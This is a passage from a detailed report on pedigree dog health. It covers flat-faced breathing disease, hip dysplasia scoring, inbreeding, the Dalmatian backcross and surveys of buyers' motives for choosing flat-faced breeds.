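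Packer and colleagues also predicted risks for individual breeds. For Pugs, the predicted risk fell from 95 per cent at a ratio of 0.03 to 48 per cent at 0.21, the longest muzzle they measured in the breed. On these figures, a breeder could halve the risk by using the longest-faced Pugs. But the prediction relied on 32 Pugs in each group and a general relationship estimated from all the breeds together.

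### Muzzle length within a breed

Liu and colleagues tested this with far more dogs of each breed (189 Pugs, 214 French bulldogs and 201 Bulldogs). After they adjusted for other measurements, muzzle ratio did not significantly predict disease in any of the three breeds. Among dogs with a ratio above 0.19, roughly the longest-faced quarter, 46 per cent still had clinical disease, compared with about 58 per cent of the whole sample.

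Nostrils were a better guide. The disease affected 25 per cent of dogs with open or mildly narrowed nostrils and 70 per cent of those with moderate or severe narrowing. In Bulldogs, the most useful measurement was neck girth divided by chest girth. A cut-off of 0.71 in males correctly identified 71 per cent of affected dogs and 69 per cent of unaffected ones, so a breeder relying on it would misjudge about three males in ten. Liu and colleagues combined the best predictors for each breed and still explained less than half of the variation in disease.

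Muzzle length might look less important within a breed than it is, for two reasons. Pugs all have very short muzzles, so a study has little variation in length to compare. The measurements are also imprecise, and random error makes a real relationship look weaker. In the check on accuracy, the average Pug muzzle was 1.16 centimetres long, and when two trained people measured the same Pug, their ratios differed by 19 per cent on average. In French bulldogs, whose skin folds vary more, the difference was over 22 per cent.

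Liu and colleagues also make an anatomical argument, which more accurate measurement would not resolve. In a very flat-faced dog, the outside of the muzzle covers only the nostrils and the entrance to the nose. The turbinates, palate and tongue lie further back, under the part of the head measured as skull length. A dog with a short skull therefore gets a higher, apparently healthier ratio, although its airway may be just as crowded.

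### Fourteen more breeds

Tomlinson and colleagues graded 898 dogs of 14 other short-headed breeds between 2021 and 2024. Only 11 per cent of Pekingese and 17 per cent of Japanese Chins were Grade 0, not much better than the 7 to 11 per cent in earlier tests of Pugs, Bulldogs and French Bulldogs. At the other extreme, only one of 32 Maltese made any abnormal noise, and it was Grade 1.

Muzzle ratio accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in whether a dog had any abnormal noise. Adding nostrils and body fat raised the figure to 20 per cent. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that treating the flat face as the primary cause of BOAS is probably an oversimplification. But Dan O'Neill, who led the VetCompass studies and took no part in this study, told Science News Explores, in *Flat-faced dogs often struggle to breathe easy*, that it confirms much of what scientists have known for decades,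 and blamed "unnaturally short skulls".

Muzzle length makes a larger difference to the risk than the 16 per cent suggests, though it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one dog. By Tomlinson and colleagues' published coefficients, a dog of healthy weight with open nostrils has about a 52 per cent chance of some abnormal noise at a muzzle ratio of 0.05, and about 14 per cent at 0.40. With moderately narrowed nostrils, the chances are about 82 and 40 per cent. The other two measures added little to the overall prediction. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, muzzle ratio alone scored 0.74 and all three measures together scored 0.75.

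The King Charles spaniel is the best evidence on the other side. It is one of the flattest-faced breeds in the study, with an average muzzle ratio of 0.05, yet 40 per cent were Grade 0, nearly four times the share among Pekingese. Something other than muzzle length must account for that difference. Within the four flattest breeds, muzzle ratio did not distinguish healthy dogs from noisy ones. It did in Boston terriers, where the Grade 0 dogs averaged 0.15 and the others 0.12.

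So the results conflict less than they seem to. Muzzle length matters a great deal when comparing a Pug with a Staffordshire bull terrier, but it is a poor guide for choosing between two Pugs, where a breeder would do better to look at the nostrils and have both dogs graded. Measurement error also matters more between two Pugs, since an error of 20 per cent could reverse their order but could not raise a Pug's ratio from 0.1 to 0.3. A minimum ratio would still need a specified method of measurement, because Packer and colleagues got a median of about 0.3 for Boxers using a tape, while Tomlinson and colleagues got averages of around 0.2 using photographs.

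### Whether a breed can keep its face

According to a summary by Ilska and colleagues, a variant of the gene SMOC2 accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in dogs' face length, and variants of BMP3 and DVL2 also contribute. The DVL2 variant also produces the screw tail of Bulldogs, French bulldogs and Boston terriers. In the flattest-faced breeds these variants are nearly fixed, which means that almost every dog has two copies, so breeders can hardly select against them without crossing the breed with another. But a variant that all Pugs share can't explain why some Pugs breathe better than others, so other genes must be involved. One candidate is ADAMTS3, because researchers have linked a mutation in it to obstructed airways in Norwich terriers, which have muzzles of ordinary length. The same mutation is common in Bulldogs and French bulldogs.

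Ilska and colleagues estimated the heritability of the breathing grade at 0.21 in Bulldogs, 0.28 in Pugs and 0.45 in French bulldogs. Breeders could therefore improve breathing by choosing parents with good grades, without crossing breeds. Progress so far has probably been slow. The tested French bulldogs that became parents had an average grade of 0.60, compared with 0.89 for those that did not. About half became parents, so the parents were roughly 0.14 of a grade better than tested dogs as a whole. From this, the breeder's equation predicts an improvement of about 0.06 of a grade per generation. This figure is rough because the heritability was estimated on a different scale from the grades. Stricter selection would bring faster improvement.

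How much breeding for better breathing would change the face depends on the genetic correlation between muzzle length and breathing, and Ilska and colleagues say nobody has published an estimate of it. If the correlation is strong, the muzzle will lengthen as breathing improves, and breeders who insist on the old look will slow their own progress. If it is weak, they can keep the face and still get healthier airways. There is some hope for this in the King Charles spaniel, though three in five of those dogs still had at least a slight breathing noise. Better airways would not directly help inflamed skin folds or ulcerated eyes.

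Judges may now have little control over these breeds. The British standard for the French bulldog has asked for well-opened nostrils since the early 1990s, yet Ilska and colleagues found fully open nostrils in only 6 per cent of tested dogs. The Kennel Club gives dogs a stud book number for success at shows. Among recently registered French bulldogs in the UK, 95 per cent had no parent or grandparent with one, compared with 72 per cent of Pugs and 60 per cent of Bulldogs. More than half of the French bulldogs were colours the standard does not recognise. In all three breeds, dogs in such colours had higher odds of clinical disease, though few of them had been tested. Show breeders helped to create the flat face, but most people who now breed French bulldogs reproduce it without any prospect of a show prize.

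## Hip dysplasia and other faults a judge cannot see

A judge can't see a dog's hip joints the way they can see a Pug's short face. No breed standard calls for hip dysplasia, a partly inherited malformation of the hip, but it has stayed common in many breeds. This is partly because breeders choose parents for other qualities, and a dog with bad hips can look and move well enough to win.

### How a hip goes wrong

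Puppies that develop hip dysplasia are born with normal hips. As they grow, the ball of the joint sits too loosely in its socket and slips partly out, so the two surfaces wear unevenly. The dog then develops osteoarthritis, which vets cannot reverse. Cases range from mild to debilitating, and mixed-breed dogs get the condition too (Oberbauer, Keller and Famula, 2017, *Long-term genetic selection reduced prevalence of hip and elbow dysplasia*).

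Many genes contribute to hip dysplasia. Oberbauer and colleagues cite studies linking it to regions on eleven chromosomes in Labradors and on seven different ones in German Shepherds. A DNA test that worked in one breed might therefore be useless in another.

Upbringing also affects a dog's risk of hip dysplasia. *Risk Factors for Canine Osteoarthritis and Its Predisposing Arthropathies* (Anderson, Zulch and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 62 studies. One followed 48 dogs and found more hip dysplasia when they could eat without limit. Another followed 501 dogs and found a lower risk in those that ran off the lead in their first three months, and a higher risk in those that used stairs every day. Weight also matters in adult dogs. *Evaluation of risk factors for degenerative joint disease associated with hip dysplasia* (Smith, Mayhew and colleagues, 2001) studied 15,742 dogs of four large breeds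 and, according to Oberbauer and colleagues, identified body weight as a risk factor. An owner can therefore reduce a puppy's inherited risk by keeping it lean, but cannot remove that risk.

### Why the show ring misses it

A judge who has a few minutes with an awake dog is unlikely to feel a loose hip, because a tense dog's muscles can hold the joint together. Even an X-ray of a tense dog may miss it. *Influence of anaesthesia on canine hip dysplasia score* (2006) compared X-rays of 3,839 anaesthetised dogs with X-rays of 1,517 dogs that had no sedation. The same person read them all without knowing which dogs were under anaesthetic, and found dysplasia in 22 per cent of the first group and 9 per cent of the second. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap came from looseness, which the reader found less often in the awake dogs.

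Lameness also appears late, usually only after a dog has reached breeding age, according to James, McDonnell and Lewis (2020) in *Effectiveness of Canine Hip Dysplasia and Elbow Dysplasia Improvement Programs*. A male can win his title and sire many litters before anyone notices that he is lame.

Hard physical work might expose bad hips sooner. *Comparative analyses of genetic trends and prospects for selection* (Lewis, Blott and Woolliams, 2013) found that the Siberian Husky had the best hips of 15 British breeds but was the only one whose genetic risk was rising. Lewis and colleagues suggest that pulling sleds once weeded out lame dogs, and that this pressure weakened as huskies became popular as pets and show dogs. British registrations rose from 829 in 2000 to 2,209 in 2010. The American evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. *Monitoring Hip and Elbow Dysplasia Achieved Modest Genetic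 Improvement* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2013) found that the husky's hips were improving faster than those of almost any other breed in the United States, where most huskies are pets too.

### The German Shepherd's back

Oberbauer and colleagues analysed the records of the Orthopedic Foundation for Animals (OFA), an American organisation that grades X-rays of dogs' joints, and found no obvious physical feature shared by the breeds with the worst hips. The German Shepherd's hip problems seem easy to blame on the sloping back of its show lines, but the OFA has rated 18.9 per cent of its German Shepherds as dysplastic and 18.8 per cent of its Golden Retrievers, which have level backs. The figure is about 24 or 25 per cent for Newfoundlands, Bloodhounds, American Staffordshire terriers and Bullmastiffs.

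The Belgian Malinois, a herding dog that resembles the German Shepherd but has a level back, has a hip dysplasia rate of only 5.2 per cent. This doesn't show that the slope is to blame, because the Malinois is also lighter and has different ancestors. A fair test would compare X-rays of show-line and working-line German Shepherds raised in the same way. The sloping back may well strain a dog's hind legs, but without such a test there is little reason to think that it causes the malformed joint.

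Size is a more likely link between breed standards and bad hips. One early study in the review by Anderson and colleagues put the relative risk of dysplasia at 3.6 for large breeds and 10.2 for giant ones. Yet the OFA rated only 4.5 per cent of Irish wolfhounds as dysplastic, compared with 16.6 per cent of Pembroke Welsh corgis, a small, short-legged breed. A standard that calls for a huge dog probably raises the risk without making bad hips inevitable. Breeders should therefore be able to improve hips considerably without changing how their dogs look. It is much harder to improve breathing in the flattest-faced breeds without changing their appearance.

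### Scoring hips from X-rays

The British Veterinary Association and the Kennel Club have run a hip scheme since 1965, and in its present form since 1983. A vet X-rays a dog that is at least a year old, and a panel of experts examines nine features of each hip for looseness and arthritis. The panel scores eight features from 0 to 6 and one from 0 to 5, so the worst possible score is 53 for one hip and 106 for the dog.

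The OFA uses seven grades: excellent, good, fair, borderline, and mild, moderate or severe dysplasia. Dogs in the first three grades count as normal. Both the British and the American scheme are voluntary.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argue that the OFA's method misses too much. They tested 439 dogs with both that method and their own, PennHIP, which measures how loose the joint is. dvm360's *Penn study looks at risks associated with hip dysplasia* reports their conclusion that even if breeders used only dogs the OFA rated excellent, between 52 and 100 per cent of the offspring, depending on the breed, would be susceptible to dysplasia. But the team counts dogs as susceptible if their hips are looser than a threshold it set, and many of these dogs may never become lame. The finding is a good reason to measure looseness directly, but it doesn't show that selecting on OFA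 grades is useless, and the long-run results suggest that it isn't.

### Decades of slow progress

Three large studies used pedigrees to separate genetic change from changes in how owners raise their dogs.

| | Lewis and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Oberbauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | British scheme | OFA, public results only | OFA, including unpublished results |
| Hip scores | 142,287 | 760,455 | 1,056,852 |
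| Breeds | 15 | 74 | 60 |
| Period | 1990–2011 | 1970–2009 | 1970–2015 |
| Average heritability | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Genetic trend | Better in 14 breeds, worse in one | Slightly better on average | Better in the breeds examined closely |

The heritabilities differ partly because the studies used different statistical models, but all three are high enough for selection to work, though progress was slow. In Britain, the genetic improvement over two decades ranged from 0.12 genetic standard deviations in the Bearded Collie to 0.82 in the Newfoundland and the Gordon Setter. In the United States, Hou and colleagues found an average gain of a tenth of one grade in 40 years. Some breeds, such as the Boxer, did not improve, and the St Bernard got worse.

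Weak selection explains much of this. Lewis and colleagues rearranged the breeder's equation to estimate how strictly breeders had selected. The British results were equivalent to excluding at most the worst 2 per cent of Bearded Collies and less than 18 per cent of Gordon Setters, the breed with the strictest selection. The American figures for Labradors imply that the parents in each generation had hips only about 0.13 standard deviations better than average.

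The official advice in Britain was lax. For most of the period, it was to breed from dogs that scored better than their breed's mean. Worse hips score higher, so a few dogs with terrible hips raise the mean and most dogs pass. Newfoundlands had a mean of 23.35, but no breed in the study had a median above 14, so a Newfoundland that scored 20 met the guideline even though more than half the scored dogs in its breed had better hips. The advice now refers to the median.

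Many breeders also used dogs with no hip score. Lewis and colleagues found that the share of fathers with a score ranged from 27 per cent in the Akita to 80 per cent in the Gordon Setter. Breeds that scored more of their parents did not improve significantly faster, however. James and colleagues suggest this may be because breeders have their dogs scored to meet other breeders' expectations and then ignore the results. A breeder who rejects a handsome male because of his hips gives up a potential champion, and judges will not reward that choice.

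Breeders could do better with estimated breeding values, which predict a dog's genetic risk from its own scores and those of its relatives. These are more accurate than the dog's score alone, and they cover dogs that nobody has X-rayed. Lewis and colleagues projected that under the old guidelines, it would take 30 years to lower the Newfoundland's median score by five points, and more than 300 years for the Bearded Collie. If breeders used only dogs with better-than-average breeding values, they projected it would take 9 years for the Newfoundland and 18 for the Bearded Collie.

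Newfoundlands have improved much faster than the slower projection. James and colleagues, who all work for the Kennel Club, calculated that the breed's median hip score fell by nearly 13 points between dogs born in 1990 and those born in 2014, and its mean by almost 16. The mean also fell in the other five breeds they studied, with the smallest drop, 3.8 points, in Rottweilers. Severe cases became rarer. Better feeding and exercise may explain part of the change, but estimated breeding values improved in all six breeds, so selection probably contributed.

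### The X-rays nobody sends

An owner usually sees the X-ray before deciding whether to submit it. Submitting it costs money, and if the hips look bad, the result may put off buyers. Oberbauer and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Paster and colleagues, which suggested that owners were more likely to submit X-rays in which the hips looked normal.

The public results looked even better because the OFA released no grades below fair until 2000. In the public records that Hou and colleagues used, only 0.83 per cent of dogs were dysplastic. Oberbauer and colleagues also had the unpublished results, and in their data the lowest rate for any breed was 2.8 per cent, in the Belgian sheepdog. The studies covered somewhat different breeds and periods, but that can hardly explain such a gap. Even the complete records leave out every X-ray that stayed in a vet's files. AI developers can create a similar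 bias by publishing only their models' best test scores.

Missing results can also make a breed's progress look smaller than it was. Hou and colleagues point out that leaving out bad hip results from earlier decades makes the starting point look too good, so the true improvement may have been larger than their estimate. They also suggest that the St Bernard may look worse than other breeds because its owners are more willing to publish bad results.

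### Closed stud books and popular sires

Hip dysplasia at least shows up on an X-ray. Many inherited diseases are recessive, which means that a dog falls ill only if it inherits a faulty copy of a gene from each parent. A dog with one faulty copy is a healthy carrier. Only a DNA test can identify it, and researchers must find the fault before they can test for it.

Suppose a champion carries one copy of a recessive disease gene. On average, half his puppies inherit it. If two of his puppies from different mothers who don't carry the gene mate, there is a one in four chance that both are carriers, and a quarter of the puppies of two carriers are ill. One in 16 of the champion's grandchildren from such matings will therefore have the disease, although he and all his puppies were healthy. Few people will notice if he sired only two litters, but if he sired a hundred, his descendants will be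 hard to avoid, and a closed stud book stops breeders from looking for a mate outside the breed.

Geneticists measure the loss of diversity with the effective population size, Ne. This is the number of dogs in an idealised, randomly mating population that would become inbred as fast as the real one. When the numbers of breeding males and females differ, a simple approximation is:

Ne = 4 × males × females ÷ (males + females)

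A breed with 250 breeding males and 250 breeding females has an effective size of 500. If breeders use only 10 males with 490 females, there are still 500 parents, but the effective size is about 39. Inbreeding rises by roughly 1 ÷ (2Ne) in each generation, where Ne is the effective size, or 0.1 per cent in the first case and 1.3 per cent in the second.

Real breeds are closer to the second case. In *Population structure and inbreeding from pedigree analysis of purebred dogs* (2008), Calboli, Sampson and colleagues studied British pedigree records. According to Imperial College London, they found that some 20,000 Boxers had the genetic diversity of about 70 dogs, and 12,000 Rough Collies that of about 50. A later study, described in BioMed Central's *What impact has recent inbreeding had on the genetic diversity* (2015), found popular sires in virtually all British breeds and no relationship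 between the number of dogs registered in a breed and how fast it becomes inbred.

Some breeds also began with very few dogs. Farrell and colleagues report that the Kooikerhondje, a Dutch gundog, descends from six males and nine females, and that 28 per cent had slipping kneecaps in 1994. The Dutch then began examining dogs before breeding them, and by 2009 the figure was 19 per cent. The Jack Russell Terrier, which the Kennel Club did not recognise at the time, had very little inbreeding because its breeders were not limited to a closed register when choosing mates.

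### How much illness inbreeding causes

Breeders express inbreeding as a coefficient, the chance that a dog's two copies of a gene are identical because both came from the same ancestor. It is 0.0625 for the puppies of first cousins and 0.25 for the puppies of a brother and sister, if the family had no earlier inbreeding. Bannasch, Famula and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of inbreeding, body size and morphology on health*, used DNA from 49,378 dogs and found an average of 0.249 across 227 breeds, about the same as if each dog's parents were brother and sister. Only 12 breeds were below 0.10, and most of those were recent crosses or old regional types.

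Pedigrees can hide inbreeding. Hou and colleagues calculated average coefficients below 0.01 in American breeds, but their records began in 1970 and they had to treat the earliest dogs as unrelated.

Bannasch and colleagues then compared inbreeding with mostly Swedish insurance records for 162 breeds. The least inbred breeds needed veterinary care 1 per cent more often than mixed-breed dogs. The figure was 22 per cent for breeds with inbreeding coefficients between 0.125 and 0.25, and 29 per cent for those above 0.25.

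Inbreeding explains only part of that difference, because the breeds also vary in size and shape. When the researchers left out the short-faced breeds and allowed for body weight, a 30-kilogram dog with a coefficient of 0.40 needed care about 10 per cent more often than one with no inbreeding. Size mattered more, with a 60-kilogram dog needing care 37 per cent more often than a 5-kilogram dog at the same level of inbreeding. Border terriers and Basenjis are highly inbred and fairly healthy, perhaps because earlier generations lost their worst genes when sick dogs failed to breed. These figures are breed averages, so they can't show how much inbreeding has harmed a particular dog. Since nearly every breed is inbred, they may also understate what a dog would gain from having unrelated parents.

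### Where this leaves the case against breed standards

About four fifths of the inherited disorders that Asher and colleagues counted had no reported link to physical shape, so rewriting every breed standard would leave most of them unchanged. That is a serious objection to blaming the standards for pedigree dogs' ill health in general. It isn't a defence of the standards for Pugs and Bulldogs, because the study counted disorders rather than sick dogs.

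Kennel clubs still bear some responsibility for these disorders because they keep the stud books closed and register litter after litter from the same male. The registration rules probably matter more here than the wording of the breed standards, and a club can change those rules without asking anyone to prefer a different-looking dog.

Some ill health has little to do with either. *Large-scale survey to estimate the prevalence of disorders* (Wiles, Llewellyn-Zaidi and colleagues, 2017) covers owners' reports on 43,005 Kennel Club dogs. Nearly two thirds had no reported condition, and the most common complaints were fatty lumps, skin cysts and skin allergies. The survey makes pedigree dogs look healthier than they are, since half of them were under four and a half years old, it left out dogs that had already died, and owners overlook a lot. Still, it is evidence against the idea that most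 pedigree dogs are visibly ill.

### The Dalmatian and the pointer

A closed stud book kept a disease going in Dalmatians after a breeder had found the cure. Most dogs convert uric acid, a waste product, into a substance that dissolves easily in urine. Dalmatians have a fault in SLC2A9, a gene for a protein that carries uric acid into the liver and helps the kidneys reabsorb it, so they pass uric acid in their urine, where it can form stones. A stone can block the urethra, particularly in males, and a complete blockage is fatal without treatment.

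The fault is recessive, and every Dalmatian in the closed register had two copies, so breeders could not select against it. They may have spread it by accident while selecting for clearer spots, though no standard required it and judges could not see it.

In 1973 the American geneticist Robert Schaible mated a Dalmatian to a champion pointer. The puppies each had one working copy of the gene, which is enough for normal urine. Schaible mated them to Dalmatians, kept the puppies that inherited the working copy (about half of each litter), and mated those to Dalmatians again. The pointer's expected share of the ancestry halved with each generation, from 50 per cent in the first to about 3 per cent in the fifth.

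The American Kennel Club registered two of the fifth-generation dogs in 1981. Members of the Dalmatian Club of America objected, and the kennel club stopped registering the dogs' descendants. Opponents argued that a dog with a pointer ancestor was not a real Dalmatian, that the spots were poorer, and that the cross might bring in new diseases. They could also say that many Dalmatians never develop stones. The concern about spots had some basis in the early generations. Further breeding could correct the spots, but it could not remove the pointer from the dogs' ancestry.

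The club's members kept Dalmatians themselves and paid the vet when a dog had stones, so the burden did not fall only on other people. They knew that burden well, but they seem to have cared more about keeping the pedigree pure than about preventing stones.

A few breeders kept breeding the dogs outside the register. In 2008 a team led by Danika Bannasch, who later led the inbreeding study, identified the mutation, which made it possible to test puppies for the working copy of the gene. The British Kennel Club registered an imported descendant of the cross in 2010. The American Kennel Club admitted the dogs in 2011, thirty years after it had registered the first two. By then the pointer's expected share of their ancestry was below 0.1 per cent. The cross had introduced a working copy of one gene but added almost nothing to the breed's diversity, because generations of mating back to Dalmatians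 had removed nearly all the pointer's other DNA.

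## What buyers know and want

If pet owners want flat faces and know what a flat face does to a dog, then breed clubs and judges are largely supplying what the public asks for. If owners don't know, the clubs have a weaker defence. Researchers have difficulty finding out which is true because they usually question people who have already bought a dog and grown to love it.

### Breathing that sounds normal

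Many owners of dogs with blocked airways don't think anything is wrong. O'Neill and colleagues' study of Bulldogs cites two earlier investigations of flat-faced dogs with brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), one by Packer, Hendricks and Burn in 2012 and one of French bulldogs by Liu and colleagues in 2015. In both, the owners of over half the affected dogs regarded signs such as noisy breathing as normal for the breed.

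Buyers can easily mistake noisy breathing for a normal trait of the breed. Someone who visits a Pug breeder may hear every adult dog snore and have no quiet Pug to compare them with. The puppies give little warning, because the throat becomes more crowded as a dog matures. One owner interviewed for *Why Are You Keeping a Brachycephalic Dog* (2026) remembered that her dog "still had a nose" when the dog was little, but that it had shrunk over time. A vet who no longer writes down noisy breathing in flat-faced breeds is unlikely to correct the owner.

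Buyers can mistake symptoms of disease for personality. Youens, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *You could get the best of both breeds or the worst*, think flat-faced dogs probably have a reputation for being lazy and needing little exercise because their breathing problems stop them from exercising. A buyer who lives in a small flat and wants a quiet dog may therefore unknowingly choose one that has trouble breathing.

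### What Danish owners wanted

*Why do people buy dogs with potential welfare problems* (Sandøe, Kondrup and colleagues, 2017) surveyed owners of four small breeds in Denmark. Danish law requires owners to register every dog, so the researchers could draw random samples of owners instead of relying on volunteers. In 2015 they wrote to 750 owners of each breed. They chose French bulldogs and Chihuahuas for their extreme shapes, Cavalier King Charles spaniels for inherited diseases not directly related to shape, and Cairn terriers as a fairly healthy comparison. About 35 per cent of the people they reached replied, and the analysis covered 846 owners.

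| | Cairn terrier | Cavalier | Chihuahua | French bulldog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of distinctive appearance (1 to 5) | 3.76 | 4.16 | 3.84 | 4.02 |
| Importance of breed attributes, including health (1 to 5) | 4.10 | 4.00 | 3.41 | 3.88 |
| "There wasn't really any planning" | 14% | 12% | 28% | 15% |
| Had owned the breed before | 43% | 21% | 12% | 13% |
| Would certainly choose the same breed next | 20% | 22% | 18% | 29% |

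Sandøe and colleagues conclude that French bulldog owners did not seem much concerned about health before they bought, but their figures don't quite support this. French bulldog owners rated breed attributes almost as highly as Cairn terrier owners did, and that category combines health with the breed itself and its behaviour, so the rating doesn't show how much health alone mattered. The evidence is clearer for Chihuahua owners, who gave breed attributes the lowest rating and were about twice as likely as the others to have bought without planning.

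French bulldog owners consulted books and professionals slightly more than Cairn terrier owners did, though neither group consulted them much. Cairn terrier owners relied more on experience, since many had kept the breed before and knew what a healthy one was like.

After buying their dogs, 12 per cent of French bulldog owners usually spent at least 5,000 kroner (about $760) a year at the vet, compared with 3 per cent of Cairn terrier owners. Fifteen per cent of French bulldog owners said their dogs had often coughed, wheezed or breathed strangely without needing a vet, compared with 4 per cent of Cairn terrier owners. Yet 62 per cent of French bulldog owners reported no frequent health or behaviour problem, partly because the dogs were young and the analysis left out owners whose dogs had died. Thirteen of the 198 French bulldogs had died, compared with 8 of the 309 Cairn terriers.

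### Buying the same breed again

French bulldog owners were the most likely to say they would certainly get the same breed next time, but about half of the Cairn terrier owners either had no plans for another dog or didn't know. Among owners who intended to get another dog, 43 per cent of French bulldog owners and 41 per cent of Cairn terrier owners were sure they would choose the same breed.

French bulldog owners were also less likely to want the breed again if their dog had frequent problems. The predicted probability that an owner would certainly choose the breed again was 31 per cent with no frequent problems, about 20 per cent with one, and 12 per cent with two. Sandøe and colleagues found no clear effect in the other breeds. The estimated effect for Chihuahuas was almost as large, but the sample of 113 owners was too small to confirm it.

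British owners have seemed more loyal. *Come for the looks, stay for the personality* (Packer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of Pug, French bulldog and Bulldog owners, in which 93 per cent wanted the same breed again. Some still warned other people about the breed. When explaining why they might not recommend it, 108 owners (8.1 per cent) mentioned overheating and 95 (7.1 per cent) mentioned breathing. One Pug owner who wouldn't change her dog "for the world" added that "their breathing issues aren't fair". These figures are low for breeds with so much breathing disease, though owners writing freely don't list everything they know.

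Youens and colleagues got a lower figure in early 2024, when 63 per cent of owners of purebred flat-faced dogs said they would consider the same breed again. Among owners of other dogs, excluding flat-faced crosses, the figure was 70 per cent. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys are hard to compare. The later one covered more breeds and included past owners. Animal charities helped to publicise it, and a fifth of its 4,899 participants worked with animals.

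The wording of the question also seems to have mattered. In the same group, 63 per cent would consider their own breed again, but only 49 per cent would consider a purebred flat-faced dog, even though their breed was by definition flat-faced. Perhaps some owners don't think of their breed that way, or like it better than flat-faced dogs in general.

An owner who would buy the same breed again may also be thinking mainly of one particular dog. In the Danish survey, 62 per cent of French bulldog owners strongly agreed that they would do almost anything to take care of their dog, compared with 43 per cent of Cairn terrier owners. Sandøe and colleagues plausibly suggest that caring for a sick dog strengthens the bond, but the link between health problems and attachment was not statistically significant across the four breeds together.

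Youens and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their further suggestion that some people want a dog that needs a lot of care. On a scale where 2 meant "disagree", owners of purebred flat-faced dogs averaged 2.03 for wanting high care needs and owners of other dogs averaged 1.93, so very few people seem to look for a sick dog.

### Health, looks and pedigree

Dog owners in the 2024 survey broadly agreed that "I wanted a dog which would be healthy" was a reason for their choice, but owners of purebred flat-faced dogs rated it modestly lower, at an average of 3.95 out of 5, than owners of other dogs, at 4.49. The flat-faced group rated liking the dog's looks lower than health, at 3.61, and owners of other dogs gave looks 3.88. By contrast, earlier research by Packer and colleagues found that appearance mattered more than health to people who chose these breeds. Some owners in the 2024 survey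 may have given the answer they thought they should, particularly after years of campaigns about flat faces.

Owners of purebred flat-faced dogs knew about the breeds' reputation for poor breathing. The survey asked what would be good about crossing a short-muzzled breed with a longer-muzzled one, and 34 per cent of those owners who answered mentioned breathing, close to the share in every other group. An owner can know that Pugs in general breathe badly and still think their own Pug is fine.

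Fifteen per cent of these owners also named the loss of pedigree or genetic purity as a drawback of such a cross, compared with 4 to 6 per cent of other owners. Among those who would not consider a flat-faced crossbreed, 35 per cent said they strongly preferred purebred dogs, while under 3 per cent said they disliked how the crosses looked. Kennel clubs had spent more than a century promoting the idea that dogs are better without ancestors from other breeds.

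In *Beauty versus the beast*, Youens, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer the extreme shapes by showing the same participants pictures made with an AI image generator and editing software. Each breed appeared in a milder form, a typical one and a "super extreme" one. Owners of purebred flat-faced dogs rated, from 1 to 10, how much they would like to own each dog. They gave the milder Pug 5.5, the typical Pug 4.4 and the super extreme Pug 2.6, and ranked the French bulldogs and Bulldogs in the same order.

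This is good news for anyone who wants healthier dogs, but the test had flaws. The milder dog always appeared first, and participants also had to judge how healthy each dog looked and how ethically it had been bred, which may have pushed them towards the more respectable answer. The pictures also changed the tail, eyes and skin folds along with the muzzle. *Selective attraction to shorter muzzles in dogs* (2025) changed only the muzzle in photographs of the same dogs and reports an attraction to shorter ones. Both results could be right if people like a short muzzle but dislike heavy wrinkles and bulging eyes. They might then welcome a Pug with smoother skin even if it still had trouble breathing.

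Participants also judged which pictures showed purebred dogs. Only 29 per cent thought the milder Bulldog was purebred, while 70 per cent thought the super extreme one was. A buyer who finds the milder dog more attractive might still reject it for not looking like a real Bulldog.

### Owners who know and buy anyway

Some buyers understand the risk and accept it. "Well the dog doesn't have to be completely healthy," one owner told the interviewers for *Why Are You Keeping a Brachycephalic Dog*. She did want it to have a sound skeleton so it could manage long walks. Another said her partner was so troubled by their dogs' breathing that he wanted the next one to be a retropug, a longer-nosed cross. She could come to terms with that. Interviews like these show that such owners exist but not how common they are.

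In a 2024 survey by Packer, Wade and Neufuss, almost one in seven owners of very flat-faced dogs said that nothing could put them off getting another. But these owners were also more likely to believe, wrongly, that a flat face does not shorten a dog's life. Their determination therefore came partly from a mistake, and correcting it might change some minds.

Learning about the health effects of flat faces would probably not change most buyers' views of flat-faced dogs. When Kenny, Freemantle and colleagues (2022) gave people this information, 82 per cent of owners of flat-faced dogs said it had improved their awareness, but only 29 per cent said it had altered their view of the dogs.

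### Dogs outside the clubs' control

Most British dogs now have little to do with kennel clubs or shows. According to Youens and colleagues, the Kennel Club says that it registers 30 per cent of the country's dogs and that 2 per cent have ever entered a show. *What Patterns in Online Classified Puppy Advertisements Can Tell Us* (Ross, Langford and colleagues, 2023) reports that the club registers about 250,000 dogs a year and that estimates of annual puppy sales run from 800,000 to 1.3 million. Those figures put the club's share between about 19 and 31 per cent.

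Danish registration figures count against blaming today's kennel clubs for unhealthy breeds. Over half of newly registered Cairn terriers had a Danish Kennel Club pedigree, compared with 20 per cent of French bulldogs and under 10 per cent of Chihuahuas. Cairn terriers were the healthiest of the four breeds and the most under the club's control. This doesn't show that registration keeps dogs healthy, since Cairn terriers have an ordinary shape anyway, but the French bulldog's popularity clearly didn't depend on registration.

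O'Neill and colleagues warn against overstating how much shows and breed standards matter to people who breed Bulldogs today. Show enthusiasts say that the most exaggerated dogs come from breeders outside their community, who also select for unusual colours that fetch higher prices. The enthusiasts have an obvious interest in saying so, but the breathing tests did find more disease in dogs of non-standard colours.

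The Bulldog's history suggests that shows bear more of the blame. O'Neill and colleagues describe how breed standards and show fashion changed the dog in the 1890s, giving it a shorter face, a heavier build and bowed front legs. From about 1900 the new dog appeared widely in patriotic pictures, and the public came to know it as the Bulldog. Modern breeders who have never read the standard still have to produce dogs that buyers recognise as Bulldogs, and most of their dogs descend from show dogs.

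Judges also seem more attached to the existing shape than other people. In a Swedish survey by Åsbjer, Hedhammar and Engdahl (2024), most owners, breeders and vets favoured measures such as a ban on breeding from individual dogs whose short noses predispose them to breathing trouble, while show judges preferred to follow the existing standards.

### How breeds become fashionable

The French bulldog became popular too quickly for any change in the breed to explain it. Its share of registrations in the utility group, one of the Kennel Club's breed categories, rose from 24 per cent in 2014 to 57 per cent in 2021. *Dog breeds and conformations in the UK in 2019* (O'Neill, McMillan and colleagues, 2023) examined records of more than two million dogs and found that, among those under a year old, only ordinary mongrels outnumbered French bulldogs.

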